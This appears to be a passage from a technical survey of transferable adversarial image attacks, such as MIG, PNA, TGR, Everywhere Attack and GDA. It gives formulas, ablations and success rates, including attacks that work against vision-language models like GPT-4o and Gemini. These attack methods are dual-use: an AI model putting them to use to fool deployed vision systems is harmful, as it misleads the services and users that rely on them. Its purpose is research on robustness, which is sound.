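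Integrated gradients also combine well with other techniques. In an attack with momentum and random resizing, replacing the plain gradient with TAIG-R's direction raised the average from 42.5% to 85.9% at the 0.05 budget, while TAIG-S's direction raised it to 66.4%.

### Adding momentum

Momentum Integrated Gradients (MIG) puts the same map into the update rule of MI-FGSM. Ma, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Transferable Adversarial Attack for Both Vision Transformers and Convolutional Networks*, designed it to transfer between the two kinds of network named in the title. With $\Delta_t$ for the integrated gradients of the current image, the rule is

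$$g_t = \mu \, g_{t-1} + \frac{\Delta_t}{\|\Delta_t\|_1}, \qquad x_t = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x_{t-1} - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_t)\big\}$$

(The published algorithm has a plus sign in the second formula. Since $\Delta_t$ explains the probability of a class, a plus sign would make the surrogate more confident if that class were the correct one, so it is probably a misprint.)

Ma and colleagues give two reasons why integrated gradients should transfer. The first is that the maps look more alike across networks than plain gradients do, which they support with a few example images. The second is implementation invariance, meaning that two networks with the same output for every input have the same integrated gradients. But plain gradients also have this property, because a derivative depends only on the function and not on how a network computes it, so invariance can't explain an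 advantage over them. It also doesn't apply to the surrogate and victim, which compute different functions.

The experiments used a perturbation budget of 16/255 and 25 steps, with 20 gradients per step. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, MIG averaged 85.1% on three convolutional victims and 50.6% on five transformers, compared with 48.4% and 22.2% for MI-FGSM. With DeiT-S, a vision transformer, as the surrogate, the gains were smaller but still large, from 52.5% to 77.7% on the convolutional networks and from 71.7% to 89.3% on the transformers.

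In an ablation with ViT-L, a large vision transformer, as the target, replacing plain gradients with integrated gradients raised the attack's success rate from 61.5% to 86.3% with DeiT-S as the surrogate and from 16.8% to 50.3% with Inception-v4. Both versions used momentum. However, the integrated version computes 20 times as many gradients, and the ablation did not test averaging over dimmed copies without the map.

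The 2026 benchmark comes close to that missing comparison, because it runs SI with momentum. Wang and colleagues report an average of 47.9% for both SI and MIG, and the two differ by at most 1.2 points on any of the thirteen models. Both reach 52.1% on Inception-v3, and on the vision transformer MIG reaches 24.8% and SI 24.5%. This is strong evidence that MIG's benefit comes from dimming the picture. The colour value that turns the average gradient into an attribution barely changes from step to step, so momentum adds little to the influence it has in TAIG-S.

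### Several baselines

MuMoDIG extends MIG by changing the path. The points on a single straight line produce gradients that are too similar to prevent overfitting, so MuMoDIG uses several baselines and randomly transforms the image to make the paths more diverse. In outline, it replaces MIG's $\Delta_t$ with an average over transformations $T_m$ and baselines $b_{mn}$:

$$\Delta_t = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathrm{IG}\big(f_y, \, T_m(x_{t-1}), \, b_{mn}\big)$$

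The attack has to map the effect of each $T_m$ back to the original pixels before averaging. The momentum and the sign step then work as in MIG.

MuMoDIG also makes each path monotonic, so that no colour value rises on one part of the path and falls on another. It makes the baselines by lower-bound quantisation, which divides the range of colour values into intervals and replaces each value with the bottom of its interval. No baseline value is therefore higher than the image value it replaces. For example, if the intervals start at 0, 80 and 150, colour values of 200, 100 and 60 give a baseline of 150, 80 and 0.

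The formula for integrated gradients shows why this could matter to an attack. Suppose a colour value is 100 in the image and 150 in the baseline, and its average gradient is 0.3. Its share is −50 × 0.3 = −15, so the attack raises the value. But the gradient is positive, so raising the value increases the class score, which the attack is trying to lower. With a darker baseline, the share always has the same sign as the average gradient. TAIG-R transfers well without monotonic paths, though, so avoiding these reversals isn't essential.

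In the benchmark, MuMoDIG averages 65.2%, 17.3 points above MIG. It reaches 79.9% on Inception-v3 and 45.4% on the vision transformer. These results do not separate the effects of the baselines, the monotonic paths and the random transformations. Random transformations can help a lot without any map. Random resizing and padding raises MI-FGSM's average from 38.3% to 49.6%, and SIA, an attack that applies different transformations to different blocks of the image, averages 71.1%.

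### Looking ahead with Grad-CAM

A map can also influence where the attacker computes the gradient. Nesterov momentum, or NI-FGSM, first makes a provisional move in the direction of the running total and computes the gradient at

$$x_t^{\text{ahead}} = x_t + \alpha \mu g_t$$

The attack then uses this gradient to take its real step from $x_t$. If the provisional move would overshoot, the gradient at the new point can correct the direction in advance.

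*ALDA* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses Grad-CAM to find the regions that the surrogate relies on most, then guides the look-ahead with them. It also adds data augmentation that disrupts the surrogate's attention, because most random transformations treat all parts of an image alike. The paper reports an average gain of about 3.6 points over the best existing attacks on ImageNet, especially against networks with defences such as adversarial training.

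Applying the map only to the provisional move avoids the main drawback of a mask, which is that it leaves the max-norm budget unused outside the hot region. The real step can still change every pixel by the full amount. For example, an attacker could multiply the provisional move by the Grad-CAM map and measure the gradient after changing only the object. That gradient would show which other features the surrogate relies on once the object is damaged.

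A gain of this size could have other explanations. Ordinary look-ahead without a map raised the average in the 2026 benchmark from 38.3% to 40.0%, and map-free augmentation often produced much larger gains.

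## Attacks that use the attention inside transformers

The best-known attack built around a vision transformer's attention weights removes part of their influence from the gradient, which makes the attack transfer better.

### Patches, tokens and self-attention

A vision transformer turns each image patch into a list of numbers called a token, which makes 196 tokens at the usual image and patch sizes. Many transformers add a class token, whose final state feeds the classifier. Each block of the network mixes information between the tokens (self-attention), then processes each token separately in a small network called an MLP.

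Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers*, write self-attention as

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{ZW^Q (ZW^K)^\top}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right), \qquad Z' = A\,(ZW^V)$$

Each row of $Z$ is a token. The learned matrices $W^Q$, $W^K$ and $W^V$ turn it into a query, a key and a value, each with $D_h$ numbers. The product of token $i$'s query and token $j$'s key gives a raw score for how much token $i$ should draw on token $j$. Softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to 1, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The new token $i$ is the weighted average of all the values, using the weights in row $i$. A layer does this in parallel in several "heads", each with its own matrices.

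### Why a large weight can mean little

An attention weight only determines how much of a value enters the average. The value may be close to zero, or later layers may not use it. Each layer also adds its output to its input, which *VEAttack* (2025) writes as $T_{l+1} = \mathrm{Attention}(T_l) + T_l$, so a patch's features still reach later layers even if no other token attends to it. In deeper layers, each token already mixes information from many patches, so a weight on one patch's token also applies to information from other patches.

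Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, use a map called Grad-ECLIP that corrects for the first problem. It scores patch $i$ as

$$s_i = \alpha_i \, (v_i \cdot g)$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the class token's attention weight on the patch, averaged over heads, $v_i$ is the patch's value, and $g$ is the gradient of the model's output with respect to the class token. Suppose one patch has a weight of 0.5 but $v_i \cdot g$ is only 0.1, while another has a weight of 0.1 and a product of 2. The scores are 0.05 and 0.2, so the patch with a fifth of the weight contributes four times as much. If the product is negative, the patch counts against the output, which an attention weight can never show.

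Some attacks target the values for this reason. *Revisiting CroPA* (2025) adds a loss on the value vectors of an image encoder, following an earlier attack that looked for the most effective part of the attention mechanism to disturb.

### Pay No Attention

Wei and colleagues' first attack, Pay No Attention (PNA), changes only the backward pass. For one token, the change in the output has two parts:

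$$dz'_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, dv_j + \sum_j v_j \, dA_{ij}$$

The gradient through an attention layer has two parts, one from changes in the values and one from changes in the attention weights. PNA sets the second part to zero in every attention layer. The forward pass stays the same, and the attack recomputes the weights at each step, but it treats them as constants when it computes the gradient.

As an invented example, suppose a token puts weights of 0.6 and 0.4 on two patches with values 5 and 1. Brightening a pixel raises the first value by 0.1 and shifts 0.05 of the weight from the first patch to the second. The change in value adds 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 to the output, and the shift in weight adds −0.25 + 0.05 = −0.2, for a total of −0.14. To lower this output, an ordinary attack brightens the pixel. PNA counts only the 0.06, so it darkens the pixel, which raises the output on the surrogate.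 If the victim's values respond in the same way but its weights barely shift, darkening the pixel lowers the victim's output.

Wei and colleagues argue that how attention responds to an image is highly specific to each model. They also expect PNA to weaken interactions between patches of the perturbation. Earlier work had linked weaker interactions to better transfer, but Wei and colleagues don't measure them. Their direct evidence comes from an experiment on ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer. They divided its 12 attention layers into three groups and blocked the attention gradient in every combination of groups. Transfer improved as they blocked more of the gradient, and blocking all of it gave the highest average success rate on other transformers, 42.5%.

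### PatchOut

The second attack, PatchOut, picks 130 of the 196 patches at random at each step and adds the current perturbation only to those patches, so the gradient changes only them. Varying the selection should prevent the perturbation from depending on one combination of patches, much as random resizing varies the input. The final image contains the whole perturbation. When far fewer patches were picked per step, ten steps were too few to build a strong attack.

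A random mask, like any mask, can leave part of a max-norm budget unused. Each patch takes part in 6.6 of the ten steps on average, so at 1.6 per step its colour values move by at most about 10.6 on average, although the budget is 16. Wei and colleagues also add a loss term that rewards a larger Euclidean norm, which probably makes up for the lost movement. The term covers the whole perturbation, and its gradient at each colour value points in the direction that value has already moved. If the attack takes the sign of the combined gradient, as its step size implies, patches outside the current selection keep moving in the same direction.

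The ablation with ViT-B/16 as the surrogate fits this account. The table gives average success rates in per cent.

| Parts used | Transformers | Convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|
| None (I-FGSM) | 27.0 | 10.6 |
| PatchOut | 34.9 | 12.6 |
| Norm term | 37.8 | 16.6 |
| PNA | 42.5 | 18.8 |
| PatchOut and norm term | 48.8 | 24.6 |
| PNA and norm term | 49.7 | 22.4 |
| All three | 59.2 | 36.2 |

Of the three parts, PNA helps most on its own. Against convolutional networks, the parts add 1.9, 5.9 and 8.1 points when used separately and 25.6 when combined. The norm term, which uses neither patches nor attention, accounts for much of the result, so the full attack's success doesn't isolate the effect of blocking attention gradients.

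In the main test, Wei and colleagues used four transformers as surrogates, 1,000 ImageNet images and the usual budget of 16/255. The full attack had an average success rate of 58.7% on other transformers and 42.6% on convolutional networks, compared with 49.1% and 35.6% for MI-FGSM. Adding momentum to the full attack barely changed its success rate on transformers but raised it to 48.8% on convolutional networks.

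### How following attention and ignoring it can both help

PNA ignores how the attention weights $A_{ij}$ would change, but it still multiplies the changes in the values by those weights, so a patch that the surrogate draws on heavily still gets a larger share of the gradient. PNA conflicts less than its name suggests with the attacks in earlier sections, which use attention to direct the perturbation.

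The feature importance-aware attack (FIA) does something similar by computing its weights once and holding them fixed. Both attacks use the surrogate to determine what matters in the current image, but ignore how that would change as the image changes. This helps if what matters in the current image is more consistent across networks than how it would change.

The two approaches make different assumptions about the attention weights. A map-guided attack needs the regions picked out by the surrogate to matter to the victim too. PNA depends less on this, because it could still work if the weights in the forward pass were a poor guide, as long as the gradient through them was a worse one.

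### Token gradient regularisation

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers with Token Gradient Regularization*, keep part of the attention gradient and remove its extremes. Their method, TGR, works on the gradient as it passes back through each block:

1. It multiplies the gradient by 0.25 at the attention weights and the MLP, and by 0.75 at the queries, keys and values.
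2. In each channel of the MLP and of the queries, keys and values, it finds the tokens with the highest and lowest gradients and sets those two entries to zero.
3. In each head's table of attention weights, it finds the two extreme entries and sets their whole rows and columns to zero.

With 197 tokens, a head's table has 38,809 entries, and the third step removes at most 784 of them, or 2%. These include the entries that a saliency map based on gradient size would mark as most important, and that a map-guided attack would therefore emphasise. TGR removes them because Zhang, Huang and colleagues regard extreme gradients as unstable and specific to the model.

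The percentages in the table are averages of the reported rates over four transformer surrogates. All four attacks use momentum, and PNA is used without PatchOut. VMI-FGSM corrects the gradient with samples from nearby images and doesn't depend on the architecture.

| Attack | Other transformers | Undefended convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 49.8 | 36.4 |
| VMI-FGSM | 61.2 | 47.5 |
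| PNA | 65.2 | 49.4 |
| TGR | 74.0 | 56.7 |

TGR's lead over PNA seems to come from the components it modifies other than attention. With ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, applying TGR to the attention weights alone fooled eight transformers, including the surrogate, 67.4% of the time on average, and convolutional networks 38.1% of the time. PNA averaged 67.4% and 38.8% in the same tests, so TGR's damping of the attention gradient worked about as well as PNA's blocking of it. TGR can also be adapted to convolutional surrogates. With a ResNet as the surrogate, a version for convolutional feature maps fooled Inception-v3 in 75.5% of cases, compared with 66.3% for VMI-FGSM.

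Zhang, Huang and colleagues attribute the gain to lower gradient variance inside the network, and show that TGR greatly reduces it. But multiplying a gradient by 0.25 divides its variance by 16 without changing its direction, so the measurement does little to explain why the attack transfers. Their test of how many extreme tokens to remove is more useful. Removing one at each end worked better than removing none, and success fell once the number exceeded three.

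### Scrambling the attention weights

PNA and TGR leave the forward pass alone. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement*, change the attention weights themselves while crafting the perturbation. In selected blocks, they replace $A$ with

$$A' = \mathrm{softmax}(A \odot M)$$

where every entry of $M$ is a random number between $1-d$ and $1+d$. For ViT-B, $d$ is 25 and the method applies to five of the twelve blocks.

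Ren and colleagues say that large multipliers push the new weights towards 0 or 1, where the softmax has almost no gradient. By the formula, though, this happens only where the original weight is large. A typical weight among 197 tokens is about 0.005, and multiplying it by a number between −24 and 26 gives at most 0.13. The softmax turns a row of such small numbers into nearly equal weights. If one patch has a weight of 0.5, its product lies between −12 and 13. After the softmax, that patch has more than half of the row's weight about three times in ten, and usually less than a tenth. The surrogate's original pattern of attention over the patches therefore mostly disappears in the chosen blocks.

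With ViT-B as the surrogate, scrambling the attention weights in five blocks raised the success rate of MI-FGSM from 51.6% to 82.1% on other transformers and from 50.2% to 78.4% on convolutional networks. If the surrogate's attention weights were a good guide to what other networks use, scrambling them should have made the attack transfer worse. The other seven blocks, or a map that also takes gradients into account, could still contain useful information.

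Blocking gradients doesn't fully explain why attacks like PNA succeed. When Ren and colleagues applied each method to the same five blocks, PNA removed the attention gradient completely and averaged 60.6%, while scrambling left some of it and averaged 80.3%. Random changes to the forward pass probably help the same way random changes to the image do, by making one surrogate behave like many.

The second half of their method adds a fraction of each token's state from the previous attack step to its current state, like momentum inside the network, and has no direct connection with attention. This half alone reached 78.4% on transformers and 79.6% on convolutional networks, and the two halves together reached 84.7% and 83.8%. Averaged over all twelve victims, the combined method was 7.0 points above the best competing method that modifies the surrogate's gradients. With three other surrogates,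 the lead was 2.8 to 6.3 points. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because Ren and colleagues tuned it for each surrogate but ran the competitors with their default settings.

An earlier attack also varied the connections between patches, but with a different aim. In *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Restructure Embedded Patches*, Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2022) rearrange the embedded patches, which they say helps the transformer keep its regions of interest on the object. The random multipliers do not tend to keep them there.

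### A relevance map for vision-language models

The Grounding-Driven Attack (GDA) of Zhang, Bai and colleagues again guides the perturbation with a map. It attacks vision-language models, which pass an image encoder's output to a language model that writes an answer. The surrogate is CLIP, a pair of image and text encoders that produce similar vectors for a picture and a matching caption.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues first compared maps from different models with the overlap score that Ye and Farnia used, applied to the top 20% of patches. Two random selections would score about 0.11. LLaVA, a vision-language model, scored 0.112 against CLIP ViT-L/14, even though it uses that network as its image encoder. The encoder's attention therefore predicted the regions that LLaVA emphasised no better than chance. Grad-ECLIP, which scores patches by their contribution to the match between image and caption,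 had a higher but still modest overlap of 0.223. Rank correlation was also higher for Grad-ECLIP, at 0.33 compared with 0.03 for the encoder's attention.

GDA uses the Grad-ECLIP map in two ways. The first gives each pixel its own limit:

$$\epsilon_i = r\epsilon + (1-r)\,\epsilon\,\frac{m_i}{\bar m}$$

Here $m_i$ is the map's value at pixel $i$, $\bar m$ is its average over the image, and $r$ is the share of the budget spread evenly. With $\epsilon = 8$ and $r = 0.2$, a pixel where the map is zero can change by 1.6, and one where the map is three times the average can change by 20.8. The budget of 8/255 is therefore an average over pixels, while the competing attacks limit every pixel to 8/255.

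GDA also uses a map in its loss. The loss pushes the adversarial image's features away from the caption and from the original image's features. For each noun phrase in the caption, it also disturbs the tokens that a separate Grad-ECLIP map links to that phrase.

Every pixel has the same limit when $r = 1$, so changing $r$ isolates the effect of the uneven budget. The table shows success rates for image captioning, in per cent. VT-Attack, the strongest competitor on these three victim models, uses no relevance map.

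| Attack | LLaVA | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VT-Attack | 46.0 | 31.4 | 31.6 |
| GDA, even budget ($r = 1$) | 48.8 | 31.2 | 35.4 |
| GDA, $r = 0.4$ | 55.4 | 39.0 | 41.2 |
| GDA, $r = 0.2$ | 56.0 | 37.8 | 41.4 |

The uneven budget adds 6 to 8 points, and without it GDA has no lead on Qwen2.5-VL. Part of this gain could come from allowing larger changes in parts of the image. A shuffled map with the same range of limits would test this, but the ablations don't include one. The perturbations were at least no more conspicuous by most measures of image quality, including structural similarity, where GDA scored 0.916 and VT-Attack 0.898.

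GDA's advantage also depends on the surrogate and the task. Against LLaVA, GDA led VT-Attack by 9.4 points with LLaVA's own encoder as the surrogate and by 5.8 with SigLIP, another image-text encoder. The lead was only 0.4 points with DINOv2, an image encoder trained without supervision. Averaged over eight victim models, GDA reached 60.7% on image classification, against 57.9% for VT-Attack, and 64.0% on questions about images, against 62.4% for the best competitor. Its leads are larger in captioning, which makes sense because it builds its map from a caption.

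With three CLIP surrogates and random changes to the input, GDA succeeded in 80.0% of captioning cases on GPT-4o, 66.8% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 81.7% on GPT-5.4, 8 to 18 points above VT-Attack. The GPT-4o result isn't strictly zero-query, because GPT-4o also wrote the captions that guide the attack, though Zhang, Bai and colleagues report that changing the captioner made little difference. Another vision-language model judged whether each caption still fitted the picture. Different judge models agreed in about nine cases out of ten, but the captioning results include no failure rate for unaltered images, so the differences between attacks are more reliable than the absolute rates.

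Methods designed for transformer classifiers did poorly in this setting. Zhang, Bai and colleagues added them to an existing attack on CLIP that succeeded against LLaVA 41.8% of the time. TGR lowered this to 35.6%, PNA to 22.6%, and PNA with PatchOut to 17.6%. Zhang and colleagues argue that these methods mainly disturb the class token, while a vision-language model reads the patch tokens. The drop on LLaVA may be large for a simpler reason, which is that the surrogate is LLaVA's own encoder, so gradients specific to the surrogate help the attack and removing them weakens it. Consistent with this, PNA lowered success much less on Qwen2.5-VL (1.6 points) and InternVL3 (5.8 points), which have different encoders.

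### Between convolutional networks and transformers

These studies take the map and the gradient from the same surrogate, so none tests whether a convolutional network's map would improve a perturbation crafted on a transformer. They do show how well attacks guided by a map transfer from one kind of network to the other.

In tests by Ma and colleagues, integrated gradients improved transfer in both directions, although most of the gain probably comes from averaging gradients over dimmed copies of the picture. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, VMI-FGSM, which uses no attention or saliency map, transferred better from ResNet-50 to all four transformers than Ma and colleagues' attack did.

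The Attention-guided Transfer Attack (ATA), which uses Grad-CAM maps, did far worse when Wei and colleagues ran it on transformer surrogates. Its success rate averaged 2.6% on other transformers and 2.5% on convolutional networks, compared with 26.2% and 14.2% for plain I-FGSM. They conclude that the regions that matter vary too much between transformers for the method to work. That could explain why the map didn't help, but it doesn't easily explain why ATA did so much worse than an attack without a map, because ATA's loss also includes the classification loss. The original settings, which came from convolutional networks, may have given the map term far too much weight. Wei and colleagues don't report ATA's success rates on the surrogates themselves, which would show whether the attack failed to transfer or failed altogether.

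## When the surrogate and the victim look at different places

Most of the attacks described so far are untargeted and weaken evidence already in the picture. Two networks that recognise a dog must both use the dog in some way, so their maps for "dog" should at least fall on the same animal. In a targeted attack, the evidence for the target class has to come from the perturbation. If the target class is "marmoset" and the photograph shows a flower crown, nothing in the photograph determines where a network will find signs of a marmoset.

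In *Everywhere Attack*, Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2025) consider this mismatch a common reason targeted attacks fail to transfer. Several other papers also report mismatched maps for untargeted attacks, but with less evidence.

### Where each network finds the target class

Zeng and colleagues attacked the flower-crown photograph with VGG-16 as the surrogate, then computed Grad-CAM maps for "marmoset" on the altered image. VGG-16's map highlighted the lower part of the crown, while ResNet-50's was strongest at the lower right of the picture. The attack failed on ResNet-50 and the other two victims.

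To measure the mismatch over 200 images, they scaled each map to the range from 0 to 1 and kept the region above two thirds. With $S$ for the surrogate's region and $V$ for the victim's, the coverage is

$$C = \frac{|V \cap S|}{|V|}$$

For an ordinary targeted attack built on VGG-16, the average coverage was 0.378 with ResNet-50 as the victim, 0.383 with DenseNet-121 and 0.251 with Inception-v3. So, on average, most of the area that supported the target class in the victim was outside the surrogate's region.

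These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how large the regions are. If $S$ covers 40% of the picture, a victim's region placed at random would have an expected coverage of 0.4. The scaling also stretches the victim's map to a maximum of 1, even when the victim's support for a marmoset is faint. In a failed attack, the victim's "marmoset region" may therefore be little more than noise, and the mismatch could be a result of the failure instead of its cause.

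Zeng and colleagues contrast this with untargeted attacks, where they say the regions for the true class tend to overlap. They cite Wu and colleagues for this claim and do not compute the coverage themselves. Applying the same measure to the true class would show how different the two cases are.

Success rates do differ greatly between targeted and untargeted attacks. A targeted attack succeeds only if the victim outputs the target class, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any misclassification. The ordinary targeted attack in these experiments already used momentum, random resizing and shifted copies, and ran for 200 steps at a budget of 16/255. It succeeded 3.9% of the time from ResNet-50 to Inception-v3, about a tenth of the rate for untargeted MI-FGSM on the same pair in the 2026 benchmark.

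VGG networks were unusually good surrogates in the untargeted tests described earlier, but here an attack that averaged 21.1% success from ResNet-50 averaged only 0.2% from VGG-16 over four victims. Apparently a surrogate that works well for erasing shared evidence can still work poorly for creating it.

### Planting the target class in every region

Since the attacker can't know which parts of the image the victim will rely on, Zeng and colleagues try to put evidence for the target class in all of them. At each step, their attack divides the image into a 4 by 4 grid and picks nine of the 16 blocks at random. For each chosen block, it makes a local image that keeps only that block and fills the rest with the dataset's average colour. It then computes the targeted loss on the nine local images and the full image together, and uses the combined gradient for the step.

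An ordinary targeted attack under a max-norm budget also changes pixels all over the picture, but those changes may add evidence for the target class in only one place. Suppose the surrogate's score for "marmoset" is $\max(a_1, a_2)$, where $a_1$ and $a_2$ measure the evidence in two blocks. Once $a_1$ is larger, the gradient goes only to the first block, and the attack might end at $(a_1, a_2) = (5, 0)$. It would then fail on a victim that depends on the second block. A local image of the second block has a score of $a_2$ alone, so adding it to the attack gives that block's pixels a useful gradient too. The attack might then end at $(4, 4)$, which is slightly weaker on the surrogate but works on a victim that depends on either block.

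The table gives the success rates, in per cent, of targeted attacks with randomly chosen target classes. For each surrogate, the rates are averaged over four victims, three convolutional networks and the transformer Swin. The Logit attack raises the target class's raw score instead of lowering the cross-entropy. CFM mixes features from other, clean images into the surrogate's internal features as interference. "All blocks" marks the versions that add the local images.

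| Surrogate | Cross-entropy | All blocks | Logit | All blocks | CFM | All blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 21.1 | 36.8 | 38.6 | 49.7 | 60.9 | 69.8 |
| DenseNet-121 | 8.7 | 30.5 | 24.2 | 38.5 | 51.6 | 61.4 |
| VGG-16 | 0.2 | 10.2 | 7.7 | 15.2 | 17.7 | 26.1 |
| Inception-v3 | 1.5 | 6.0 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 12.7 | 26.8 |

The local images helped in every row, and also when the target was the class that seemed least likely for the image. In that test, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, they raised the Logit attack's success rate from 25.8% to 36.1%. On Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-recognition service, they raised CFM's successes from 26 to 47 out of 100 images. Zeng and colleagues counted an attack on the service as successful if the target appeared anywhere in the list of labels it returned.

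The gain is larger for cross-entropy than for the Logit attack with three of the four surrogates. The difference between the losses may explain this. If $p$ is the probability of the target class, the slope of the cross-entropy with respect to that class's raw score has size $1 - p$. A local image with $p = 0.99$ has a weight of 0.01 in the combined gradient, and one with $p = 0.6$ has a weight of 0.4. Cross-entropy therefore gives more weight to blocks where the marmoset probability is still low, while the Logit loss gives every block the same weight.

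### Whether coverage explains the gain

With the local images, coverage rose to 0.645 for ResNet-50, 0.638 for DenseNet-121 and 0.504 for Inception-v3, as the explanation predicts. But coverage would also rise if the surrogate's hot region simply grew, and that region is probably larger when the surrogate detects marmosets in several places.

Zeng and colleagues provide better evidence that the attack creates several objects. They computed perturbations on a plain grey image and then added them to 1,000 photographs. When the target was "chickadee" and the surrogate was an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the ordinary perturbation contained one large bird, and the new one contained at least four small ones. On VGG-16 with the cross-entropy loss, the new method raised the share of photographs that a single perturbation pushed into the target class from 19.2% to 61.5%. These rates were measured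 on the surrogate itself, so they show that the perturbation works across many photographs but don't establish that it transfers to other networks.

Zeng and colleagues offer a second explanation, which doesn't depend on which regions the victim uses. An ordinary attack builds its target from patterns that depend on each other across the whole image, and this dependence tends to harm transfer. A block that has to be effective on its own can't depend on distant pixels. To separate the two explanations, one could take all the local images from the region the surrogate's own map highlights. If transfer improved just as much, coverage would not be the reason.

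Their ablations are ambiguous on this point. Success grew with the number of sampled blocks and levelled off at about ten of the 16. Block size made little difference, except that a 3 by 3 grid did worse. The attack sampled all nine blocks of that grid, so every step covered the whole picture and poor coverage can't be the reason. Zeng and colleagues attribute the drop to the lack of randomness, but using all 16 blocks of the 4 by 4 grid also removes the random choice, and success did not drop in that case. The attack also processes ten images per step where the baseline processes one, so part of the gain could come from averaging over more varied inputs.

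This is consistent with the shared-feature argument for the true class. For the target class, Zeng and colleagues reject the idea of a shared location, but their attack still needs the networks to recognize marmosets by similar features. Otherwise ResNet-50 would not recognize the small marmosets crafted on VGG-16, wherever they were.

### Several maps from one model

In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Block Shuffle and Rotation*, Wang, He and colleagues (2023) compared the Grad-CAM maps of the surrogate and a victim on adversarial images from existing untargeted attacks that transform the input. The maps differed, and they argue that this limits transfer.

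They show this only with example pictures, and the maps could differ simply because the attack fooled one network and not the other. An older example, based on a single photograph, shows that a victim's map doesn't have to shift for an attack to work. In *Defense-guided Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Qiao and colleagues (2020) used Inception-v3 to make five adversarial versions of a photograph of a castle, and all five fooled Inception-ResNet-v2. The victim classified three of them as "mosque", and its maps for those three stayed close to the map for the clean photograph. For the other two, the map moved away, and the victim classified them as "church" and "theater curtain".

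Attacking several surrogates together would average over their maps. Wang, He and colleagues seek the same variety from a single surrogate by rearranging the image. Their attack, block shuffle and rotation (BSR), cuts the image at random into a 2 by 2 grid of blocks, shuffles them, rotates each by up to 24 degrees in either direction and fills the gaps with zeros. A network that relied on a horse's legs being under its body has to use something else once the legs are above it. Hiding part of the object would also force the network to use the rest, but the hidden pixels would have no gradient. Inception-v3 still classified about 86.8% of the rearranged images correctly.

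At each step, BSR averages the gradient over $N = 20$ such copies:

$$\bar g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_x L\big(f(T_i(x)), y\big)$$

Backpropagation through the rearrangement $T_i$ returns each block's gradient to the block's original place. The average then replaces the plain gradient in MI-FGSM.

In their tests with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and a budget of 16/255, BSR averaged 93.8% on three undefended victims. Admix, which blends in a little of other images, was the next best of the six input transformations, averaging 79.0%. Extra computation probably explains little of the lead, because Admix already uses about 15 gradients per step. Shuffling and rotation each improved on MI-FGSM when used alone, and combining them worked best. Rotating the whole image as a single block was the weakest setting. Cutting the image into more than 3 by 3 blocks reduced transfer, presumably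 because too little of the object remained recognisable.

BSR never computes a map, so Wang, He and colleagues use maps only to explain why it works. If their explanation is right, BSR's adversarial images should have more similar maps on the surrogate and the victim than other attacks' images do, but they don't measure the similarity. Shuffling blocks also varies the input more than resizing does, which could help whether or not the maps become more alike. They explicitly accept the shared-feature argument. They expect networks to share salient features and doubt only that one map of one network shows them all.

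### Faces

A face fills nearly all of a face photograph, so two networks can rely on quite different parts of it. A face-recognition network turns each photograph into a list of numbers, and two photographs count as the same person if their lists are similar enough. An attacker can try to make two photographs of one person count as different people (dodging, the counterpart of an untargeted attack) or make photographs of two people count as the same person (impersonation, the counterpart of a targeted attack).

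Li and Shao (2025), in *Attention-aggregated Attack for Boosting the Transferability of Facial Adversarial Examples*, overlaid feature-level gradients on a face for several networks and found that each network concentrated on different features. The networks shared no common order of importance, unlike people, for whom a 1970s psychological study ranked the features as forehead, eyes, mouth, chin and nose. An attack on the features one network relies on may therefore leave intact the features another relies on.

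Li and Shao also noticed that the surrogate's map moves to other features as an attack proceeds. After MI-FGSM has damaged the eyes, for instance, the surrogate may depend more on the mouth. They use these later maps as stand-ins for the maps of other networks. Their attack, AAA, first runs MI-FGSM on the surrogate for $N$ steps and adds up the gradients at a middle layer:

$$I = \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \frac{\partial s(x_k, x^r)}{\partial h(x_k)}$$

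Here $s$ is the similarity between the altered photograph $x_k$ and the reference photograph $x^r$, and $h$ are the layer's activations. AAA then goes back to the clean photograph and, for dodging, lowers the activations weighted by $I$.

Suppose the gradients for the eyes and the mouth are (3, 0), (1, 2) and (0, 3) at three steps. MI-FGSM attacks mainly the eyes at first and the mouth at the end. AAA uses the total, (4, 5), so it attacks both features throughout. AAA is the same as the feature importance-aware attack (FIA), except that it uses a series of adversarial images instead of randomly masked ones.

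Li and Shao tested AAA on 3,000 pairs of photographs at a budget of 8/255. The table gives average success rates in per cent over the 12 pairings of four networks that differ in both architecture and training loss. LGC is an earlier attack on face recognition that randomly covers small squares around the eyes, nose and mouth.

| Attack | Dodging | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 70.2 | 48.3 |
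| LGC | 71.9 | 49.6 |
| MI-FGSM with random resizing | 74.7 | 52.1 |
| AAA | 75.9 | 53.0 |
| AAA with random resizing | 81.3 | 57.7 |

AAA gains about 5 points over MI-FGSM in both tasks. Random resizing gains nearly as much without a map, but the two combine well, so they probably help in different ways. The tests include neither FIA nor the Neuron Attribution-based Attack, so they don't show whether following the surrogate's map as it changes gives better weights than masking or dimming the photograph.

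Impersonation is harder than dodging, but the gap is much smaller than the gap between targeted and untargeted attacks on ImageNet. One likely reason is that every face already has eyes and a mouth in known places, so the attacker only has to change existing features, not create a new object. The success rates also depend on how similar two photographs must be to count as a match.

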